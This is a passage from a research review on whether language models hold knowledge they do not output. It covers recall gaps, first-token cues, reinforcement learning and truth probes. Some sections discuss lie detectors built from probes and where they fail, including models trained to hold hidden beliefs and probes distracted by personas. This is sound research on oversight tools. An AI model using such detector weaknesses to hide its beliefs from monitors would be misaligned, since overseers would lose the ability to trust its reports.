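| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
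| Gemma 3 (27B) | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but the share they encoded and couldn't recall even with thinking also grew, from 13% to about 32%.

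Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. A model's limited capacity to store facts can't explain most of this difference, though earlier studies usually gave it as the reason for errors on obscure facts.

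### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two items, but as known only if it passes all four. This difference alone would produce a gap, even if the questions were no harder than the completions. For example, if a model had a 90% chance of passing each item, with or without the context, and the results were independent, it would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴).

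Real results for the same fact aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller than this. GPT-5's results by question type give a better idea of the effect's size. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, both forward questions for 82.9%, and both reverse questions for 74%. Counting only the forward questions would cut the failures from about 35% of encoded facts to 17%. The forward questions are also the fairer comparison, because both encoding items test the fact in the order of the source text.

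Training on "A is B" often leaves a model unable to answer a question that starts from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. Their evidence is that reverse questions were about as easy as forward ones, or easier, when the model could choose from four options. But the options may let the model answer using only the forward link. If a question about the Boardwalk lists "Oasis" as an option, the model can start from the band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk.

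The long context may also help a model guess. For example, before the model is asked for the bassist of the band Love and Money, the context names the other founding members, which narrows the possible answers. The researchers tried to choose facts that can't be guessed from the text, and the smallest Gemma model passed only 14% of the encoding tests, so most of the answers aren't obvious. But a larger model could make better guesses by combining the context with other knowledge. Testing a model on facts from after its training would help check this, since any success would have to come from the context.

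The same chat model completes the text and answers the questions, with instructions to reply briefly in each case. The gap therefore shows that recall depends on the context. Because these results don't compare the chat model with a base model, they don't show that post-training or the assistant persona caused the failures.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. For GPT-5, thinking raised recall by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, nearly closing the gap between the two question types.

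Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking helps a model find a fact it has stored, because each fact takes only one step to state and because thinking helped most with encoded facts. They also consider that thinking might let a model infer the fact from others, or might make answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. The models also gave the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts, which counts against luck.

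The evidence suggests retrieval but doesn't rule out inference. A model that has encoded a fact probably also knows more about the subject, so inference would succeed more often on encoded facts too. The benefit of reasoning may also depend on training. Simply prompting the larger Gemma models to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one correct answer out of eight, but less likely to be right consistently.

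### Supplying the first token of the answer

Another way to test for a failure of recall is to give the model the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the assistant's reply and let the model continue. They compare this with human tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people can often recall a word once they are given its first sound.

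The experiments covered 16 open chat models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions in English. The main results exclude single-token answers, since the first token would then be the whole answer. Giving a model the correct first token fixed between 22% and 49% of its errors, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 (70B), it fixed 47% of the errors and made 4% of the correct answers wrong.

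The first token has to be the right one. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by an average of 23 percentage points. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, while a general opening phrase made no difference.

The correct token might still help by giving away information. Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris on learning that the host city starts with "P". To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tried each question with both the first token of its own answer and that of its partner's. A question about an Olympic host city might get the start of "Paris" and the start of "London". The model had given the two starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7, and neither question's correct start was among the model's leading candidates.

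Either token usually changed the model's answer. Llama 3.1 (8B) abandoned its original answer on 74% of questions when given the correct start and 78% when given the wrong one, so following a cue is not evidence that a model has information about the answer. But on 60% to 67% of questions, the four models in this test were more confident, meaning their token probabilities were less spread out, when continuing the correct start than the wrong one. For a model with no information about which start was correct, the figure would be about 50%.

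The preference is therefore real but modest, and much of the improvement from the cue may still come from the information it contains. The preference also didn't enable the models to correct their own answers. The researchers had Llama 3.1 (8B) generate an answer from each of 36 possible first characters and rate the results. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually gave its highest rating to the answer it would have given anyway.

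The researchers compared the cue with sampled reasoning, which doesn't use the correct answer as a hint. Llama 3.1 (8B) reasoned through each question 16 times. At least one attempt reached the correct answer for 77% of the errors that the cue had fixed, which the researchers take as evidence that the model had encoded most of those answers. However, the same was true for 59% of all the model's errors, so reasoning fixed these errors only moderately more often than errors in general. With 16 attempts, some of the correct answers may also be guesses.

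### Training a model to recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can make correct answers easier to recall. They trained three chat models to give short factual answers without reasoning. The model produced several answers to each question, and training raised the probability of the answers a judge model accepted relative to the rest. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't have learned the tested facts from the training.

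They ran three other kinds of training for comparison. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 (8B) | OLMo 2 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

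Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy on TriviaQA and PopQA, though usually by less, and training on one of these datasets improved accuracy on another. Reinforcement learning made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, where the models initially answered about 4% to 5% of questions correctly.

Reinforcement learning must have changed the ranking of the models' answers, because making their top answers more likely wouldn't explain these results. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers from the original models improved accuracy only slightly, so the correct answer often wasn't the most common one before reinforcement learning. The ranking changed even for facts that weren't in the training data.

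Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from each original model and counted how often the correct one appeared. Among the Natural Questions items that the original model had got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% of those where it had appeared at least 65 times. Training also fixed 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared.

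A model may be able to produce an answer that doesn't appear in 128 samples. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 128 more than a quarter of the time. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, although a probe ranked them first. Training seems mostly to have made rare correct answers common. With 256 samples, the original models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones, but the trained models needed only one or two samples to match what the originals achieved with 16 or 32.

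The questions whose answers had never appeared in the 128 samples were also the most useful for training. Training on them alone, about 18% of the data, produced 83% of the gain from the full dataset. A separate run on an equally large set of questions that the model already answered correctly in at least half of its samples produced 31%. Correct answers to the hard questions occasionally appeared during training, and the reward made them more frequent.

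Some of the measured improvement may have come from the form of the answers. The researchers checked the judge model against people on 200 answers, and every disagreement was a correct answer that the judge had marked wrong. Agreement rose from 89% before reinforcement learning to 95% afterwards. If this small sample is typical, about six percentage points of the gain came from the judge marking fewer correct answers wrong. That would be less than half of the gain on Natural Questions, but it could account for most of the gain on TriviaQA for Llama, which was also about six points.

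Training never supplied the tested facts, so the remaining gain is good evidence that the networks contained correct answers that ordinary questions didn't bring out. Unlike the gain from the cue, it also didn't depend on giving the model part of the answer.

### When a direct question reveals more

A model's direct answer can also be more accurate than its other outputs. For the largest models Song and colleagues tested, direct answers about grammar were more accurate than judgments based on sentence probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), models described the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced it when simulating the group's answers.

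In an invented example, 60% of a group supports a policy and 40% opposes it. A model might reply "60% support, 40% oppose" when asked to estimate the split. If it is asked 100 times to answer as a member of the group, it might express support 95 times. Each of those replies is plausible, but together they overstate the group's support for the policy.

Post-training could contribute to this pattern by concentrating probability on the preferred reply. The model may still have learned the true split from surveys and other text, and it can state that split because a single answer can give the whole distribution. A researcher who looked only at the sampled replies or their token probabilities would underestimate what the model has learned about the group.

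## Training a probe to find answers the model does not give

A model's sampled answers can understate what it has learned about a group's opinions, and they may also leave out facts it has learned. To find these facts, researchers train a probe on the model's hidden states to score proposed answers.

### The procedure

To train the probe, a researcher first collects right and wrong answers to questions whose correct answers are known. Some researchers invent the wrong answers, but a model usually assigns invented answers a low probability, so the probe may learn to detect probable text instead of correct answers. Others have the model answer the questions and label its replies right or wrong. Most of the right answers then come from questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe may only learn to detect familiar questions.

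Gekhman and colleagues try to avoid both problems with what they call knowledge-aware probing. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. For each question, they use the greedy reply as the right answer and an incorrect reply sampled at temperature 2 as the wrong one. They didn't test whether the other ways of collecting answers produce worse probes.

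Next, the researcher runs each question and answer through the network and saves the hidden states. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The prompt should stay the same throughout. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that even a simple instruction to judge correctness can change what a probe learns.

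The researcher then chooses a layer and a position in the text, usually by training a probe for each candidate and comparing the probes on a separate set of questions. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), most earlier work used the final token of the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found a better position for long replies. If the reply begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they read the hidden state at the last token of "Hartford". For the chat version of Mistral (7B) on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the whole reply. Middle to later layers often worked best.

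A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Probes placed there can predict whether a model will succeed, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses them for this. But they give every answer to a question the same score, so they can't identify the right one.

The probe is usually a logistic regression, which computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

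where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that right answers score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0. The network's own parameters don't change.

The researcher tests the probe on facts that were not in its training set. Splitting the questions at random may not ensure this, because if the training set gives B as the spouse of A, it also gives the answer to a test question about the spouse of B. Gekhman and colleagues therefore checked that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

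Finally, the researcher compares the probe with the best score available from token probabilities on the same answers. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but without this comparison the researcher can't tell whether the token probabilities contain the same information.

### Early truth probes

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth probe without labels, because they wanted a method that would still work when people can't tell whether a model's answers are correct. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses two versions of each yes-or-no question, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No", so one version must be true and the other false.

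The two hidden states also differ because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. They then train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), by minimising

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]².

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25, so a probe can't achieve a low loss by always outputting 0.5. Two probabilities of 0 give a loss of 1.

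A probe that swapped true and false could satisfy both terms equally well, so Burns and colleagues evaluated both interpretations and kept the more accurate one. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after those were corrected for favouring one label. A logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

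The researchers also placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This barely affected most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's hidden states still held the information when its answers got worse. However, six of the ten datasets asked for a judgement about a supplied text, such as whether a film review was positive, so the results give little evidence about stored facts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the feature such a probe finds may not be knowledge.

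Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a probe trained on labeled statements works on new subjects. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by substituting another item's property, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network, not a linear classifier. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

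The probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT (6.7B) and 83% for Llama 2 (7B), both base models, compared with 50% for guessing. These are the best results from five layers, so they are slightly inflated. When OPT was given five labelled statements and asked to judge another, it was right only 54% of the time.

The classifier was less accurate on 245 statements that OPT had written itself. At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was 64% because it called too many statements true. Raising the score needed for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

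Azaria and Mitchell also argue that sentence probability is a poor guide to truth. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62. But these sentences differ in length and wording. Probability was a better guide when only one word changed. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" was about 63 times as probable as the same sentence with "baseball".

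In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on LLaMA (7B) to classify proposed answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. Each probe read the output of one attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, and the paper reports a 40% difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

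It isn't clear which figures give that difference, since only 31.6% of LLaMA's own replies were true, about 52 points below the best probe. The two tasks also differ in difficulty. LLaMA had to write true answers to questions designed around common misconceptions, while the probe only had to label proposed answers as true or false. Labeling them all false would have been right about 56% of the time.

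Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of selected heads towards the average for true answers while LLaMA generated its replies, which raised the share of true replies to 49.1%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt had about the same effect (49.5%), so the model could also produce many of these true answers without direct changes to its internal states.

Orgad and colleagues compared probes with several scores based on the model's outputs, using ten datasets and the base and chat versions of Mistral (7B) and Llama 3 (8B). In the main results for the two chat models, the probe had the highest AUROC on every dataset. Its lead over the next-best score ranged from 0.04, for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, to 0.33, for Mistral on WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The probes were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, an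 advantage the other scores lacked. On tasks that required different skills from the training dataset, the probes rarely did better than token probabilities.

The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on trivia, WinoBias and mathematics. Some gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on groups of questions where the model was mostly wrong or split its answers between two options. These gains are partly due to how the groups were defined. In one group, a single wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, so choosing the most common answer always failed and no other rule could do worse.

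### A definition of hidden knowledge

A high AUROC over a whole dataset doesn't show that a probe can identify the right answer to a question. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions correctly and 100 hard ones incorrectly. A probe that scored answers only by how easy the question was would have an AUROC of 1, even though it would give every answer to the same question the same score.

Gekhman and colleagues' degree of knowledge avoids this problem, because it compares answers within each question. For a scoring method S, they write it as

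K = (right–wrong pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs).

K is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question because of the cost. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of questions with a perfect ranking.

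Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only token probabilities and internal if it can use hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance variation would explain. One probe that meets this standard is enough, even if a better one exists. But no experiment can try every external score, so a finding of hidden knowledge always depends on which ones the researchers tested.

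The researchers tested three measures: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability normalised for length, and P(True). Asking the models to rate answers in words or numbers worked poorly in early trials.

The study covered the chat versions of Llama 3 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Gemma 2 (9B). Each model answered about 1,700 test questions on four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has a single answer. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. They added the dataset's reference answer if the model hadn't produced it, which happened on 64% of questions.

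Another language model, Qwen2.5 (14B), labelled the answers right or wrong. After checking 1,080 labels by hand, the researchers estimated that over 99% of all labels were correct. A high figure is easy to reach, however, because most answers are plainly wrong. On the product questions, about 9% of the answers labelled right were wrong. Labelling errors affect K\* most, since one wrong label can change it from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

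The probe was a logistic regression trained on 2,000 other questions, 500 for each relation. Training on half as many gave nearly the same results.

### Scoring the answers about the Volvo B58

One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table lists Gemma's scores for all six candidate answers. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as right.

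| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

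Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" is more probable than every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" is the least probable answer and adds none, so K, the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, is 3/8, or 0.375. Length normalisation moves the longer "BMW Group" above "Volvo", which leaves two correctly ordered pairs and a K of 0.25.

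P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" much higher, above three of the wrong answers and tied with the fourth, "BMW Group". It ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8, or 0.625. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1.

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but its scores would be misleading as confidences. All six are below 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 would reject every answer. "Volvo" also scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group", so a small change in the probe could have made K less than perfect for this question. K doesn't reflect how narrow that margin is, because it ignores the size of the gap between scores.

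### The size of the gap and the effect of P(True)

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and relation, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. Its average advantage over the best external score was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%.

The choice of questions makes the relative gap somewhat larger. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was right, so there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. They mention that K could instead be set to 1 for these questions. In the example, that would change the averages to 0.54 and 0.724, reducing the gap from 40% to 34%.

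P(True) was the best external score in every case. It doesn't depend on how the model would phrase its answer, and a model can often classify an answer as correct even if it would rarely generate it.

The definition compares the probe with the best external score, so knowledge that P(True) reveals doesn't count as hidden. Llama's gap is small mainly for this reason, as the probe's advantage over the other two scores was much larger. The assistant may still give a user the wrong answer in such cases, so it can leave out information that the definition doesn't count as hidden.

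The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers to the same kinds of question, while the P(True) prompt contained no examples. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests on base models, adding examples to the prompt slightly improved the ranking by P(True). A classifier trained on the three external scores together would be a fairer comparison and might reduce the gap further.

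### Right answers that the models never produced

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. More sampling would probably have changed little. For Mistral's answers about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

The researchers added the reference answer to the candidates to test whether the probe recognised it. On 9% of all questions, the model had never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. A stricter count includes only questions where the model produced no right answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and where the probe's ranking was perfect. These made up 7.2% of questions, or about 13% of those on which every sample was wrong.

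Ranking answers at random would still put the reference answer first one time in five when there are four wrong candidates, and about one time in 200 when there are 200. The labelling figures for the marriage questions imply more than 200 distinct answers per question on average, so chance can't explain many perfect rankings there. Chance could matter more for questions with few candidates, such as the one about the Volvo B58.

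The probe could also have learned to prefer probable answers, since all the correct answers in its training data were greedy replies. This preference would have lowered the scores of answers the model almost never gives, so it can't explain why the probe ranked those answers first.

### Letting the probe choose

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the models' answers by choosing from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

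| Way of choosing | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's highest score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's highest score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

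The probe increased average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, but by only 1.4 points over choosing the most probable sample. When the samples included a right answer, the probe chose one only slightly more than half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the right answers it missed were lucky guesses by the model.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point from the probe. This is possible because K rises whenever a right answer moves above a wrong one, while accuracy improves only if a right answer comes first. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean that a probe will greatly improve a model's answers.

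Adding the reference answer raised the average to 32.0%, which is how often the probe chooses the right answer when it is available. The models couldn't reach this accuracy with this method, because the researchers had to supply answers that the models hadn't produced.

### Other tasks, larger models and base models

Gekhman and colleagues limited the study to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling, labelling and scoring so many answers took a lot of computation. Calderon and colleagues found that much larger commercial models also fail to recall facts they have encoded, but they used different prompts and no probes. The four relations cover only a small part of what a model might know, and K doesn't measure whether the model knows related facts.

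*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) comes closest to a new test, and concludes that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already available in the model's outputs. In its controlled task, a model judges whether something is valid. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked the cases well without training, at 0.887 to 0.980. A probe improved this by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

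The models' answers were less reliable than this ranking because the cut-off between "YES" and "NO" was in the wrong place. Adjusting that one number made the answers as reliable as the ranking. When a misplaced cut-off makes the assistant's answer wrong, a researcher can recover the right one from the token probabilities without a probe.

This isn't a direct replication, because judging validity in a controlled task differs from recalling who married whom. Gekhman and colleagues found a clear advantage for the probe in models of about 8 billion parameters, so model size can't explain the difference between the two results. Testing both methods on the same factual questions, with models of several sizes, would show how much of the difference depends on the task.

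Gekhman and colleagues also tested only chat models, because these are the ones people use, so their results can't show whether post-training hid the knowledge or the base models already had the same gap. Probes do find information about correctness in base models, including the two that Azaria and Mitchell tested. Orgad and colleagues could predict whether a model would consistently answer a question correctly, and their predictions were slightly better for the base versions of Mistral and Llama 3 than for the chat versions. But neither study measured K, so none of this work tested how post-training affects hidden knowledge.

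## Checking what a probe has found

Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than any score they computed from token probabilities, but a good ranking doesn't show what the probe detects in the hidden states. Right answers tend to concern familiar subjects, come from easy questions and be ones the model would label correct if asked. A probe that detected only one of these properties could still appear to detect truth.

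### Learning the task from the labels

A hidden state usually identifies the word at its position, so a flexible probe with enough training data can memorise a label for each word, even if the network computed nothing related to the label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise.

In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave each word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "river" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus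 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The linear probe was nearly as accurate on the real task, and its result is much stronger evidence about ELMo. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points, with an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task.

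Critics accept that probes need a baseline but question the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked the least selective when measured with control tasks but the most selective on other tests. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

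*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still presents control tasks as a check on probes. Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning let a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 (7B), so the real probes had detected more than position.

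Most truth probes are linear, and researchers test them on new facts, where memorising the training questions doesn't help. But the same record company can be the right answer to a training question and a candidate for a test question, so a probe might still benefit from memorising answers. A suitable control would give each answer a random label, keep that label wherever the answer appears, and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

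### Finding a different feature

A probe can also pick up a real feature of the hidden states that isn't truth. This is a particular danger for methods that use no labels, such as Burns and colleagues' search for a feature that takes opposite values when "Yes" and "No" follow the same question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the question can meet this requirement. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h then has a loss of

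[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0,

which is the lowest possible, although the probe ignores the answer to the question. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the methods find in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it was added. Two simpler methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and Burns and colleagues' method did so perfectly from many of its random starting points.

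Another experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism, so the example answers showed her identifying each text's topic correctly unless it was a company. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies. Probes trained with the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

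These probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could succeed in the film review test by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. But they expect even better methods to have trouble telling the network's beliefs from other people's, because a network that predicts text benefits from representing what many different people believe. Each person's beliefs can be consistent, so consistency can't identify the network's own best estimate of the truth.

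Training with labels is the obvious remedy, and a logistic regression trained this way worked well in all of these experiments, but labels rule out only the features that differ from truth in the training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which uses labels, and Burns and colleagues' method, and reported that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The model was LLaMA (30B), according to the short version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue on conceptual grounds that these methods are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs, even if it has any.

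Newer probes have similar trouble. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the falsehoods, particularly when the right and wrong answers came with the same persona prompt. They recommend training probes on data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

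*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, including two probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models, which is evidence that probes can detect something related to lying. But the probes and a classifier based on token probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

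### Better calibration without more knowledge

A probe that detects correctness may still not reveal answers that the model was confidently getting wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with token probabilities in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science questions with two options) and CREAK (true and false statements). The table gives accuracy for GPT-J.

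| Dataset | Token probabilities | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Some earlier work had treated such gaps as evidence that models "lie". Liu and colleagues instead distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- In confabulation, the token probabilities strongly favour a wrong answer, while the probe is unsure.
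- In "deception", the token probabilities strongly favour a wrong answer and the probe strongly favours the right one.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the token probabilities do better on others.

The paper's example of a gap is the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, but the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. Confident contradictions like this were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. On both datasets, the token probabilities were right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. CREAK had a significant number of these contradictions, but the probe also made many errors there.

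Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the probes' advantage comes from better calibration on uncertain answers. They reject the claim that the models lie, because most disagreements occur when either the probe or the token probabilities are uncertain. Even a confident contradiction would not be enough to show lying, which in people involves reasoning about what someone else believes. They attribute the disagreements mainly to different prediction pathways. Combining the probe's score with the token probabilities did better than the probe alone in four of six cases, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

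The CREAK result may also depend on the prompt. Accuracy of 50.4% on true and false statements is about what a model would get by nearly always favouring the same word, and training a probe would correct that preference. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and think a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially.

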